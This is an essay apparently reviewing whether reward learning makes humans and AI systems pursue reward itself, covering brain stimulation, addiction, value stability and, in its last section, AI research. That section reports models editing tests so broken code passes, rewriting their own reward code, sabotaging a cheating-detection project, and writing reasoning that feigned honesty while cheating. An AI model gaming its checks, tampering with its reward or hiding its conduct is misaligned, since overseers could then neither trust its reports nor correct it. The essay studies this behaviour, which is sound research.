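People also may not enjoy this kind of stimulation very much. Heath's 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports that patients will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The button one man pressed most gave him the frustrating feeling that he was about to remember something. In 2008 Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens of three severely depressed patients. The patients mostly couldn't tell whether the current was on, but one suddenly decided to visit Cologne Cathedral,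 and another wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains such cases by separating wanting from liking. With Valenstein, he found that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they didn't show more signs of enjoying sweet tastes than usual. His *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that a drug that raises dopamine in healthy people doesn't raise their ratings of pleasure. The dopamine released by amphetamine is a poor guide to how much people like the drug, but a better guide to how strongly they want more.

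If Berridge is right, a person who presses all day may do so because the current made her want to, not because she weighed up her options and decided that reward is best. Her pressing is strong evidence that reward signals can change behaviour, which Turner accepts, but weaker evidence that people value the signal itself.

### Most people who try a drug

Studies of drug use have much larger samples. Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010) used interviews with a large sample of Americans to estimate how many users of four drugs become dependent (*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*). The last column comes from the same team's work on how long dependence lasts.

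| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some point in life | Time until half had quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | about 26 years |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | about 14 years |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | about 5 years |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | about 6 years |

Most people who try cocaine, which acts directly on the dopamine system, never become dependent on it, even though those who try it are probably more vulnerable than average, since cautious people tend not to. Nicotine is the exception. It was legal, cheap and socially acceptable for most of these people's lives, and smoking a cigarette doesn't disrupt the rest of the day. According to Stanford's *The ancient origins of the addiction-prone mind*, someone who smokes a pack a day takes about 200 puffs, or 73,000 small rewards a year, most of them during ordinary activities such as drinking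 coffee.

The sociologist Lee Robins studied what happens when access to a drug changes suddenly. She and her colleagues interviewed about 900 soldiers who had returned in September 1971 from Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and pure enough to smoke. In her general sample, about a third of the men had tried heroin there and about a fifth had been addicted to some narcotic. The army had begun to test soldiers' urine before they flew home, and kept back those who failed. Half of the men who had been addicted tried heroin again after returning, but only about 5% became addicted again in the first year, and about 12% within three years.

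These results surprised people who thought that heavy heroin use always leads to permanent addiction. A fifth of the sample became addicted in Vietnam, so the results don't show that the men's original values protected them there. At home, heroin was weaker and more expensive, and the men were back among their families, no longer bored and frightened. Robins's study can't separate the effects of these changes.

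In 2007 Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. In 2018 Venniro and colleagues found that rats with a history of taking heroin or methamphetamine nearly always chose time with another rat over the drug. So a good alternative can matter more than direct access to the reward system.

### A value that keeps rising

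David Redish, a neuroscientist, tried to explain why some people can't stop in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). In ordinary learning, the prediction error shrinks to zero as the learner comes to expect a reward. But cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the user expects it. Redish therefore changed the error to

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D),

where D is the dopamine that the drug produces by itself. The error can never fall below D, so the learner's brain always registers the drug as better than expected.

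Suppose a meal and a dose of the drug each bring a reward of 1, and nothing follows either. Let D be 0.5, and let the learner add half of each error to the value of having the meal or taking the dose.

| Trial | Value of the meal | Error after the drug | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.63 |
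| 5 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.63 |

The meal's value levels off at 1, while the drug's value keeps rising by 0.25 with every dose. If the user's job has a value of 5, the drug overtakes it on the eighteenth dose. This can happen without her ever deciding that reward matters more than her job. The result depends on the minimum error. If D were just added to the reward, the drug's value would level off at 1.5, like that of a slightly better meal.

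The model also predicts that blocking should not occur with drugs. Once an animal has learned that one cue predicts a drug, a second cue should still gain value, because the error never disappears. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats and cocaine, and found that the first cue blocked the second, as it does with food. The model also implies that long-term users should become less likely to quit over time, because the drug's value keeps rising, but Gene Heyman's *Addiction and Choice* (2013) finds that roughly the same proportion of dependent people quit each year. Redish and colleagues later described the process in the model as one of several ways decision-making can go wrong.

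An AI could get hooked without anything like D. If it can rewrite its reward function, an enormous r would be enough.

### Gambling on prescription

Some people's reward systems change without their trying to get more reward. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, eating and sexual behaviour, and found at least one of these in 17.1% of those who took agonists and 6.9% of those who didn't. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed patients over time and estimated that about half of those who took agonists developed such a problem within five years, compared with about an eighth of the others. The problems gradually faded after patients stopped taking the drugs.

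Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation, because people who take the same drugs for restless legs sometimes develop the same compulsions. One theory is that the drugs hide the dips in dopamine that follow a disappointment. In 2004 Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly found that patients on medication learned better from good results than from bad ones, while patients off medication did the opposite.

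A small made-up calculation shows how this could produce a gambler. A slot machine costs 1 to play and pays 5 one time in ten, so a player gains 4 on a win and loses 1 otherwise. An ordinary learner's estimate settles around the true average, −0.5, and he stops playing. If medication reduces every negative error to a fifth of its size, the estimate V settles where

0.1(4 − V) = 0.2 × 0.9(V + 1),

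which gives a V of about 0.79. The patient now expects to gain from a machine that is steadily taking his money.

These patients are probably the best evidence that an adult's values don't make him immune to a change in his reward signals. A man who has disapproved of gambling all his life can start doing it at 65 because of a tablet. But about half of the patients on agonists in Corvol's study didn't develop a problem, and those who did wanted to gamble or shop, not to take more of the drug. (A few do take too much of it.)

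### The experience machine and the mathematician's pill

Philosophers have tried to imagine wireheading without its drawbacks. In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank and believed it was all real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in. Dan Weijers later put the case to students, and 84% said they would refuse.

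Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refused the machine partly because they didn't want to leave a familiar life. In 2010 he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% wanted to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% wanted to stay, and when he said they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. The jail wouldn't have made so much difference if people only cared about living in reality. But about half of those who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave a life they knew, and it is hard to see why they would if they didn't care about reality at all.

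People's answers also depend on what they are offered. Hindriks and Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people would enter an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure while they went on living in the world. These surveys don't quite test wireheading, because the machine supplies convincing experiences of friends and achievements, whereas an electrode supplies only the reward signal. People who say no on a questionnaire also aren't giving up any real pleasure.

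In a 2025 exchange with Byrnes, a reader suggested that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The reader asked why she would refuse if people learn partly from reward.

Byrnes answered that no innate circuit rewards proofs. He guessed that the mathematician wants the proof because it would satisfy her curiosity and make people admire her, both of which innate circuits do reward. He then varied the pill. If it would lead her to work out something else that felt important and earn the admiration of people she respects, she would take it and settle for a different problem. If it gave her a false memory of the proof, she would refuse, because the plan includes neither real understanding nor real admiration. If it copied only the good feeling, she would see it as something like cocaine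 and refuse it too. If someone instead secretly told her the proof and let her take the credit, at least some mathematicians would accept.

This plausibly explains how someone can pursue what her circuits reward without pursuing the reward signal. It is also rather flexible, since Byrnes can explain both acceptance and refusal by changing his assumptions about what she finds rewarding. To explain why some people would turn down undeserved credit, he adds that social rewards depend on what a person is thinking, so admiration under false pretences may not feel good. He admits that he doesn't fully understand these drives. A good test would be to predict which versions people accept.

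The reader wasn't convinced. An agent that isn't very clever might enjoy a video of its reward button being pressed, a cleverer one would want the real button, and a still cleverer one might go for the wire behind it. The reader thought learning from reward was unlikely to stop at the right point, so evolution or imitation must have taught people to care about the real world. Byrnes replied that a video brings no reward, so the agent soon loses interest in it. The wire would bring reward, but an agent that already loves the button would avoid it, for the same reason people with foresight avoid cocaine. His reply shows that such an agent could be stable, but not how often training would produce one.

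### Sweeteners, pornography and proxies

Milder ways of exploiting the reward system are very common. Sweetness used to be a sign of sugar, and a diet drink provides the sweetness without the sugar. Pornography provides the sight of sex without a partner, and a game can provide a feeling of progress without anything getting done. One critic of Turner's essay on reward thought delicious food was the best example of human wireheading, because it is legal, socially acceptable and everywhere. Turner replied that this made him think it slightly more likely that an AI would care a lot about reward for its own sake, but he noted that most people don't build their lives around food.

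Few people seem to build their lives around pornography or gaming either. In a national survey by Grubbs, Kraus and Perry (2019), 11% of American men and 3% of women said they were addicted to pornography. Stevens and colleagues (2021) combined studies from many countries and estimated that about 3% of people have a gaming disorder, or 2% counting only the more careful studies.

Someone who drinks diet cola usually wants a sweet drink, not activity in her reward circuits. By the definitions in the first section, she is reward hacking rather than wireheading, because the signal still comes through her tongue but she defeats the purpose for which natural selection favoured a liking for sweetness. This supports the view that learners exploit a badly chosen reward, as the boat in *Coast Runners* did, but it is weak evidence that they care about reward itself.

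In the main article of a debate in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza defined proxy failure as when a system pursues a goal by rewarding a measurable stand-in that then no longer tracks the goal. For example, officials in colonial Hanoi paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and some people responded by breeding rats. John and colleagues think the brain has a similar weakness, since it ranks possible actions by a dopamine signal that only approximates what is good for the person, and drugs can drive this signal directly.

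Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, adds that companies now design products to exploit this weakness, and that many economists count the resulting sales as an improvement in welfare because people chose to buy. A person's reward system is therefore exposed to companies that keep adapting, unlike a fixed reward button.

Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, objects that addictions and ordinary goals depend on the same reward process. In his view, only their timing separates them, because an addiction produces preferences that don't last. One cause may be that people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gradually, so that a reward of size A after a delay of t has a present value of

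V = A / (1 + kt).

Suppose k is 1 per day, a night of drinking is worth 30, and feeling well is worth 60 but arrives two days later. Ten days before the night, the drinking is worth 30/11, or about 2.7, and feeling well is worth 60/13, or about 4.6. On the night itself, the drinking is worth 30 and feeling well only 20. So the person sincerely plans to stay sober and then drinks. Portenoy's patient behaved similarly when she gave up her stimulator and then demanded it back.

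By this standard, she wasn't a reward optimizer, because she didn't *reliably* prefer the stimulation. This isn't very reassuring if the concern is how she spent her days. An AI that only sometimes preferred reward to its task could still do a lot of damage at those times.

Ainslie offers a different answer to the puzzle of the mathematician. People can reward themselves in their imagination, but a reward that anyone can have at any time loses its value. A goal keeps its value if it stands out from the alternatives, as a genuine Matisse does. On this view, the mathematician refuses the pill because a proof that anyone could get from a pill would be worth very little to her.

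### Why most people abstain

The five main explanations predict different things about a button that really is free, safe and private.

| Why people abstain | What would happen with the free button | Would it restrain an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Their learned values oppose it | People who foresee its effects would refuse, but some who pressed by accident would get hooked | Yes, if the AI cares about other things first and can foresee the effects |
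| They have poor access | Most people would press | Only while developers keep the reward system out of reach |
| They become satiated | Most people would press, then stop for a while | Only if its reward falls with repetition |
| Other people would disapprove | More people would press if nobody could find out | Only if it cares about approval |
| Selection removed easily exploited systems | People would resist old temptations better than new ones | Only if developers do something similar |

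Access matters, as the soldiers in Vietnam showed. But anaesthetists handle very pure opioids every day and know exactly what the drugs do. Warner and colleagues (2013) studied 44,612 Americans who trained in anaesthesia between 1975 and 2009 and found evidence that 384 of them, or 0.86%, had developed a substance use disorder during their training. Some cases must have escaped notice, and doctors who are caught can lose their careers. Even so, poor access can't be what restrains the rest. An AI's access could be better still, since its reward may be a number on a computer it can already use.

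The decline in smoking is also evidence against access as the main explanation. More than half of American men smoked in the mid-1950s and only about one in eight did by the early 2020s, although any adult can still buy cigarettes. Higher taxes explain some of the decline. Much of the rest probably came from people learning that smoking causes cancer and from growing social disapproval, but their effects are hard to separate because both changes happened over the same period.

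Byrnes would say that approval is itself an innate reward. In an exchange with Byrnes, another participant gave the example of a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death to keep a secret, and thought that evolution must have built in something that resists reward. Byrnes answered that the man also gets reward from imagining his comrades' admiration, and that this reward may outweigh the pain. If so, apparent resistance to reward is sometimes one reward outweighing another, and an AI without social drives wouldn't show that resistance. Choices people make in private would be the best evidence here, but researchers rarely see them.

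Satiation limits food and sex, and may limit admiration too. Byrnes suggested that friends don't form a group and admire each other all day because admiration soon stops being exciting when it comes from someone who will admire you whatever you do. The rats with hypothalamic electrodes and Portenoy's patient show that direct stimulation can bypass these limits. Strengthening satiety may also help with drugs, since some people who take Ozempic and similar medicines, which imitate a hormone that makes people feel full, have found that they want less alcohol. Keith Humphreys, an addiction researcher at Stanford, says this will be a big deal if trials confirm it. A developer could give an AI's reward function the same kind of limit, but it would help only if the AI couldn't remove it.

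Natural selection can't have prepared people for electrodes or refined cocaine, which are too recent, but it may have protected them against older ways of getting reward without achieving anything. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, pointed out in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that if people could switch on the pleasure of success at will, they would have no need to achieve anything. Imagining a meal doesn't satisfy hunger, presumably because ancestors who could satisfy their hunger that way would have starved.

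Alcohol is an intermediate case. Ainslie notes that in some populations, selection seems to have favoured genes that make alcohol less attractive. One such variant, common in East Asia, makes drinkers flush and feel sick. But Higuchi and colleagues (1994) found that the share of Japanese alcoholics who carried one copy of this variant rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 13% in 1992. Genes don't spread that fast, so something about drinking in Japan must have changed. The inherited protection therefore depended partly on social habits.

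The explanation from learned values fits the widest range of cases. It accounts for people who refuse what they haven't tried, as well as the woman with the dial and the patients on agonists, whose reward signals changed before they had a chance to object. It can't easily explain why so many people knowingly start smoking, unless they don't expect to become addicted themselves. To test it properly, researchers would have to offer a harmless version of the button to people who fully understand it, give it to others without explanation, and compare how many in each group keep pressing it.

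It is also the explanation that carries over most easily to AI, since it requires only prior goals and some foresight. Selection could also carry over if developers discarded every model that tampered with its reward. But they could discard only the models they caught, so selection would also favour models that are good at hiding their tampering.

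## Whether human values are stable

Learned values can keep people from wireheading only if they last. A woman who refuses an electrode at thirty because she loves her children may accept one at fifty if she has stopped loving them. Pope and Turner think such attachments usually last, and they count this as evidence about learning in general. Their favourite example is a person who grew up loving dogs and would still want them around if she became immensely powerful.

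The example combines three claims: that values last for years, that they survive a large gain in power or ability, and that they include care for weaker beings. The hope that a powerful AI will treat people well depends on all three, but some are better supported than others.

### The same people years later

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts personal values into ten broad kinds, including benevolence (concern for the people one knows), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), power, tradition and security. One of his questionnaires describes imaginary people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Researchers can give the same respondents the questionnaire again years later.

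Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) tracked the values of nearly 4,000 New Zealand adults over three years, and Vecchione and colleagues (2016) followed 270 Italians for eight years from the age of about 20. In studies of this kind, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores on a value is typically between 0.5 and 0.8, and it tends to be lower for young people and over longer gaps. Personality traits are about as stable. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 studies and found correlations over about seven years of 0.54 for people of college age and about 0.74 for people between 50 and 70.

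Some of the apparent change is noise, because people answer the same question a bit differently from one week to the next. A simple correction is to divide the long-term correlation by the correlation over a few weeks, when values have presumably stayed the same. If the long-term correlation is 0.6 and the short-term one is 0.75, the corrected figure is 0.8.

A correlation between people's scores at two ages only measures whether they keep their rank. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara score 5, 4 and 3 for concern about strangers at 25, and 3, 2 and 1 at 55. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though all three have become much more callous. For AI, the change in level matters more, because an AI could remain the kindest of a hundred while all hundred became cruel.

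The importance people give to particular values can change. Older people tend to care more about tradition and security and less about novelty, though some of this may be a difference between generations. Moving to a new country can change people's values faster. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo (2011) questioned 145 people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland, and found that universalism and security became more important to them. In a later follow-up, the same researchers found that the migrants' values had moved back towards their earlier ones. This suggests that changes in values brought on by new circumstances can partly reverse.

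People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that adults of all ages reported more change over the past decade than slightly younger adults expected over the next one. Faulty memory could explain part of the gap, but the finding is still a reason to be careful about a dog lover's confident prediction of what she would do with great power.

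The claim that values last for years is fairly well supported for broad values in adults. It is less clear for particular attachments, which these questionnaires don't measure. A man's benevolence score could stay the same through a divorce and a second marriage, even though the person he would do anything for had changed.

### What power does to people

Much of the laboratory research on power gives participants very little power. In one experiment by Galinsky and colleagues (2006), students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then drew a letter E on their foreheads. Those who had written about having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking other people's perspectives. But the Many Labs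 3 project repeated one of the paper's experiments at about 20 universities and didn't find the effect.

In a well-known 2010 study of "power posing", Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that standing in an expansive posture changed the hormones of their 42 participants and made them take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues tested this with 200 people in 2015 and found that the posture made them feel more powerful but didn't affect their hormones or risk-taking.

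Experiments that give people real control over money are more informative. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had some participants act as leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would get. Leaders could take more for themselves, but doing so shrank the total. Those with more followers and more options did this more often. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty did it less at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) came to a more hopeful conclusion, that power makes people more selfish if being moral matters little to them and less selfish if it matters a lot. So it isn't settled whether power changes people's values or mainly lets them act on the ones they have.

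Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate what power does to people from what kind of people get it. To address this, Enemark and colleagues (2016) compared politicians in Zambia who had narrowly won an election with others who had narrowly lost, since the two groups should have been much alike beforehand. In games played for money, those who had held office were more likely to return favours. This change is not obviously bad, because returning favours in politics can mean either keeping promises or paying back bribes.

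Wealth gives people a kind of power too. Piff and colleagues (2012) reported that richer people behaved less ethically, based partly on evidence that drivers of expensive cars cut off pedestrians more often. But when Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) deliberately delivered letters to the wrong Dutch households, rich households were much more likely than poor ones to pass them on.

Dictators are imperfect evidence of how stable human values are, even though a few had almost unlimited power over millions of people and many used it horribly. They had usually fought their way to the top, so they were hardly typical to begin with, and even they needed generals and tax collectors who could turn on them.

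No one has observed a person gain superhuman ability. In the experiments, students control some money for an hour, and the field studies involve people who still answer to voters, courts and neighbours. One critic of Turner's said he wouldn't trust someone who had held all the power in the world since birth and had learned that destroying the other side could end any conflict. The research on power doesn't contradict his view or strongly support it.

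Turner has some evidence about a milder gain in ability. Physicists still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics, even though the theory describes a friend very differently from how a child imagines one. Programs in some theoretical models of AI would fail to keep their values through such a change. For example, a program that values diamonds by searching its model of the world for carbon atoms would have nothing left to value if it adopted a theory of physics without atoms. People manage this kind of change well enough that it would be useful to explain how they do it.

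Another critic thought Turner overstated how stable people's values are. In his view, people "sorta-kinda" keep their values when their picture of the world changes, but often adjust them and then tell themselves they believed the new version all along. For example, someone who loses her faith may still value charity but stop caring about purity, and sincerely say that charity was the point from the start.

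### Dogs, pigs and strangers

Humanity has near-total power over dogs and hasn't wiped them out. There are hundreds of millions of dogs, and many owners would run into a burning house to save one. Owners also neuter them, decide whom they may meet and sometimes have them put down. Someone who loves dogs wants them to exist and to be happy as she understands happiness, but that isn't the same as letting them have what they want. People who hope to keep control of their own future would want more than this kind of love from an AI.

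Dogs are also a favourable example, since people treat many other animals worse. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan, so most Americans who love dogs also eat pigs. It is hard to predict whether an AI would see humans as more like dogs or more like pigs.

Critics raised similar doubts about how people treat each other. Most people care a lot about a few others, less about the rest, and hardly at all about some. One critic added that many people will harm others once someone persuades them that those others are enemies. In the 1994 Rwandan genocide, some people attacked neighbours they had known for years. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the violence, or about 14 to 17% of adult Hutu men.

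There is also good evidence on the other side. Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% of the time when it did. Most employees risked little by keeping the wallet, and the owner was a stranger.

Turner and Pope accept that people vary enormously in how much they care about the weak, and they treat this variation as data about how caring develops. If some people come to care about animals and others don't, something in their brains or experiences caused the difference, and researchers could look for it. A vegan reader offered himself as an example. He added that developers need to make only one artificial system kind, not a whole civilisation, so they could copy whatever produces unusually kind people.

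Pope made a related argument. Choosing the most caring person out of n takes log₂(n) bits of selection, so choosing one in a thousand takes only about 10 bits. If so little selection makes a large difference, he thinks the underlying process could be pushed much further. This assumes that we can recognise the most caring person. If we measure how caring someone *seems*, a skilled con artist could rank first. If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of a thousand people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but if our measure correlates with real caring at only 0.5, the person we choose will on average be only about 1.6 above it.

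The critics think the variation shows that human learning doesn't reliably produce kindness. They add that many people have already studied why humans treat each other well, and that the reasons found so far, such as roughly equal power, wouldn't apply to a superintelligent AI. Pope and Turner reply that nobody can know this without understanding the mechanism in detail. They point out that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes. One reader objected that this is like announcing that nuclear forces contain a lot of energy without saying how to extract it.

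Each side is right about a different use of the evidence. Variation among people helps someone who wants to find out what makes people kind, just as doctors learn from comparing those who get a disease with those who don't, but it offers little reassurance about how an AI will turn out. Turner says he wants to understand how values form well enough to build an AI that cares about diamonds, or about pressing green buttons, if he chose. He doesn't want to argue that because alignment works well for dogs and people, it will probably work for something slightly smarter. People often use the dog example to make the argument he rejects.

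### If people could rewrite themselves

People's values may seem stable mostly because people can't change themselves very much. One critic suggested that we use the word "values" for the parts of ourselves that stay the same within these limits. If people could edit their own minds and become far more intelligent, he expected that different parts would stay the same and most of what we now value would disappear.

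Turner answered by imagining pills that would each change his values in a way he fully understood. One would make him care only about paperclips, and another would make him enjoy killing. He asked whether anyone really expected him to choose a pill that would leave him wanting almost nothing he wants now.

People's values can change a long way in small steps. If each revision keeps 99% of what a woman valued just before it, about 37% of her original values remain after 100 revisions (0.99¹⁰⁰), and less than 1% remain after 500. She might approve every step, because each time she judges by her latest values. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an extreme case in which a somewhat altruistic being repeatedly improves itself, for reasons that are rational at every step, and ends up destroying all life. He also imagines people who live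 as computer programs and, under pressure to be efficient, hand over one part of their thinking after another until nobody is left.

Turner's reply works if the woman can foresee where the whole series of revisions leads, since she could then refuse the first one or check each against a record of her original values. But people can rarely foresee real changes that well. Few know how having a child or joining a religion will change them, and some go ahead partly because they hope to become different.

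Pope's account of values makes it harder to settle whether they are stable. In the AXRP interview, he said that what we call values differ from our other habits of thought partly because we would want to keep them, and partly because other people approve of them. A programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at JavaScript than at Python, but she wouldn't take one that stopped her being a good person. The account captures a real distinction, but if values are by definition what a person would keep, it follows almost automatically that people would keep their values. If she edited away her loyalty to her old friends, someone could always say that it had never been one of her real values.

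### Judging people by their own standard

In another forum debate, a critic argued that similar circular reasoning undermines the optimists' whole case. Optimists say that the brain's reward system aimed at certain values and that people mostly ended up with them. But nobody can observe what the reward system "aimed" at, so people infer it from human behaviour. They then infer human values from the same behaviour and find that the two agree. The critic compared this to a magician who lets you pick a card, looks at it, and announces that it was the card he wanted you to pick.

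One critic thought that if most people spent their lives tricking their reward systems, everyone would regard that as normal and as part of human values. He argued that terrible behaviour that was common would either destroy a society or stop seeming terrible. He complained that optimists could therefore count any trait as a success.

| Trait | Example | How an optimist can explain it |
|---|---|---|
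| Common and good | Empathy | Learning worked |
| Rare and bad | Psychopathy | Learning worked for nearly everyone |
| Rare and good | Boundless compassion | Nobody expected learning to produce this |
| Common and bad | Selfishness | It is mild, or just part of being human |

His opponent answered that behaviour isn't the only evidence, since researchers can also study the brain and artificial networks. An anthropologist 100,000 years ago who somehow understood the innate reward circuitry could have correctly predicted that people would care about their own group, love their children and want revenge. Her reasoning would not be circular, because she would have based the prediction on the circuits and not on watching people. But no real anthropologist has made such a prediction, and neuroscientists still lack a full list of what the circuits reward.

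The critic also thought that she would have been right for an unhelpful reason. Looking after allies and punishing enemies helps people keep their influence, so one could predict both without knowing anything about reward. An AI with no rivals wouldn't need to do either to keep its influence, so one couldn't predict what it would want this way.

The optimist pointed out that people rarely behave lovingly for 25 years and then turn on their families, as some researchers fear an AI might. The critic replied that such a betrayal rarely gains anyone much. He was certain that some people, though by no means all, would pretend to be loving for 25 years if it would give them control of the world.

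The circularity objection is strong against the claim that human learning turned out well, because the only judges are the people it produced. It is much weaker against the claim that values persist, because a psychologist can record what someone cares about and ask again after that person emigrates or takes office. The person's values could have changed or stayed the same, and the migrants to Finland showed each result in turn.

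The critic listed some facts about people that could have been different, including how much they vary, how they behave in unusual situations, how much outside enforcement they need, and how far their actions differ from what they say they want. He would most like to know what people do when nobody can impose lasting consequences on them. Records of this are scarce, partly because a record can itself have consequences. Such situations also usually take some effort to arrange, and the people who make that effort may not be typical.

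## What reward-trained AI systems come to pursue

Researchers can put an AI system in a situation where its choices have no lasting consequences, see what it does, then restore the earlier copy and try again. They can't do this with people, so AI systems allow a more direct test of each side's predictions about training by reward.

Turner and Pope expect a system to care more about things that accompanied reward in training, such as working code, than about reward itself. Their opponents expect a capable system to notice that all its tasks have reward in common, and to pursue reward. A third possibility is that if a language model gets most of its character from the human writing used in pretraining, later rewards may mainly affect which of the characters in that writing it resembles. Byrnes thinks imitation explains most of the good behaviour of today's chatbots, so he doesn't expect a system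 that learns mainly from reward to behave as well.

Much of the recent evidence is about cheating, which has at least three possible explanations. When a coding model edits the tests so that its broken program passes, the edited file alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The model may be pursuing reward and editing the tests to get it. Its goal may be to make the tests pass, because passing went along with reward in training. Or it may just have a habit of editing tests when it gets stuck.

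### A coin, some keys and a piece of cheese

The simplest experiments use small networks that play video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Only the coin brought reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ran past it to the far end, still getting over obstacles and avoiding enemies.

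In another of their games, the network got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers later supplied far more keys than chests, the network kept collecting keys it had no use for.

These networks received only pictures of the game and no text about reward, so they can't have wanted reward in any sophisticated sense. The results show that reward can make a system pursue something that merely accompanied it, as Turner's account predicts. They leave open what a system would choose if it also understood reward.

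The CoinRun results only partly support Pope's view. The person in his example grew up with dogs and came to love them, whereas the network trained with coins and came to favour the end of the level. During training, the coin and the end of the level had coincided with reward equally reliably, so the reward did not favour pursuing the coin. Moving the coin in only about 2% of the training levels made the character miss it much less often. A network that always ran right would then have lost at most about two coins in a hundred levels, so even a small difference in reward helped.

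Turner's group (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) then examined the internals of one such network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Langosco's team had trained the network to steer a mouse through mazes to some cheese, which was always near the top right-hand corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path.

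Eleven channels inside the network tracked where the cheese was. Artificially raising the activity in one of these channels at a chosen point in the maze often drew the mouse to that point, although there was no cheese there.

The mouse's behavior looks a lot like the work of two shards, one for cheese and one for the corner, with the situation affecting which one guides the mouse. The mouse also seems to have learned more than a fixed routine, since it could find its way to a new target. But it had no way to tamper with its reward, so the study doesn't show whether it would have.

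### Cheating that spreads

Language models allow a harder test of Turner's view because they learn about reward from text before anyone rewards them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) rewarded a model first for flattering users and then for more serious kinds of cheating. Finally, they gave it access to what looked like the code that computed its reward, and it rewrote that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

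Turner counts this as support for his prediction, since the model could easily have tampered with its reward but almost never did. That's reasonable, though a model might also leave the code alone because it doesn't notice the opportunity. Developers have since used reward training much more heavily.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that as a model learned to cheat on coding tests, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. They had taught the model about ways to cheat, partly by training it on documents that described them, and then trained it by reward on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks where the cheats worked. When the researchers asked it to help with a project on detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Further training on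 ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

The researchers repeated the reward training, but this time the instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

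This is hard to explain if reward only strengthens whatever the model does. The model cheated and earned reward under both sets of instructions, but the instructions changed what it learned about how to behave elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that human writing associates forbidden cheating with dishonest people, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also picks up other things such people do. Permission to cheat weakens that association, much as someone can bluff at poker without becoming a liar at home. The result supports the third expectation, that text supplies much of a model's character. It is weaker evidence of a desire for reward, since most of the misconduct earned the model nothing.

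Human learning may work similarly, since Byrnes thinks the effect of a social reward depends on what a person is thinking when she gets it. But a child who cheats at a board game doesn't usually start sabotaging her parents' work, perhaps because she already has a more settled character.

Other teams have found weaker effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the experiment with publicly available models and tools. The attempt produced some misconduct beyond the cheating itself, in amounts that depended on the set-up. The worst individual examples came when the prompt told the model about the cheats, but some runs where the model learned about them from documents instead had a higher overall rate of misconduct. In some runs with an extra penalty in training, the model learned to cheat while its written reasoning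 described an honest attempt at the problem. These runs produced less of the wider misconduct than runs where the model reasoned openly about the cheat.

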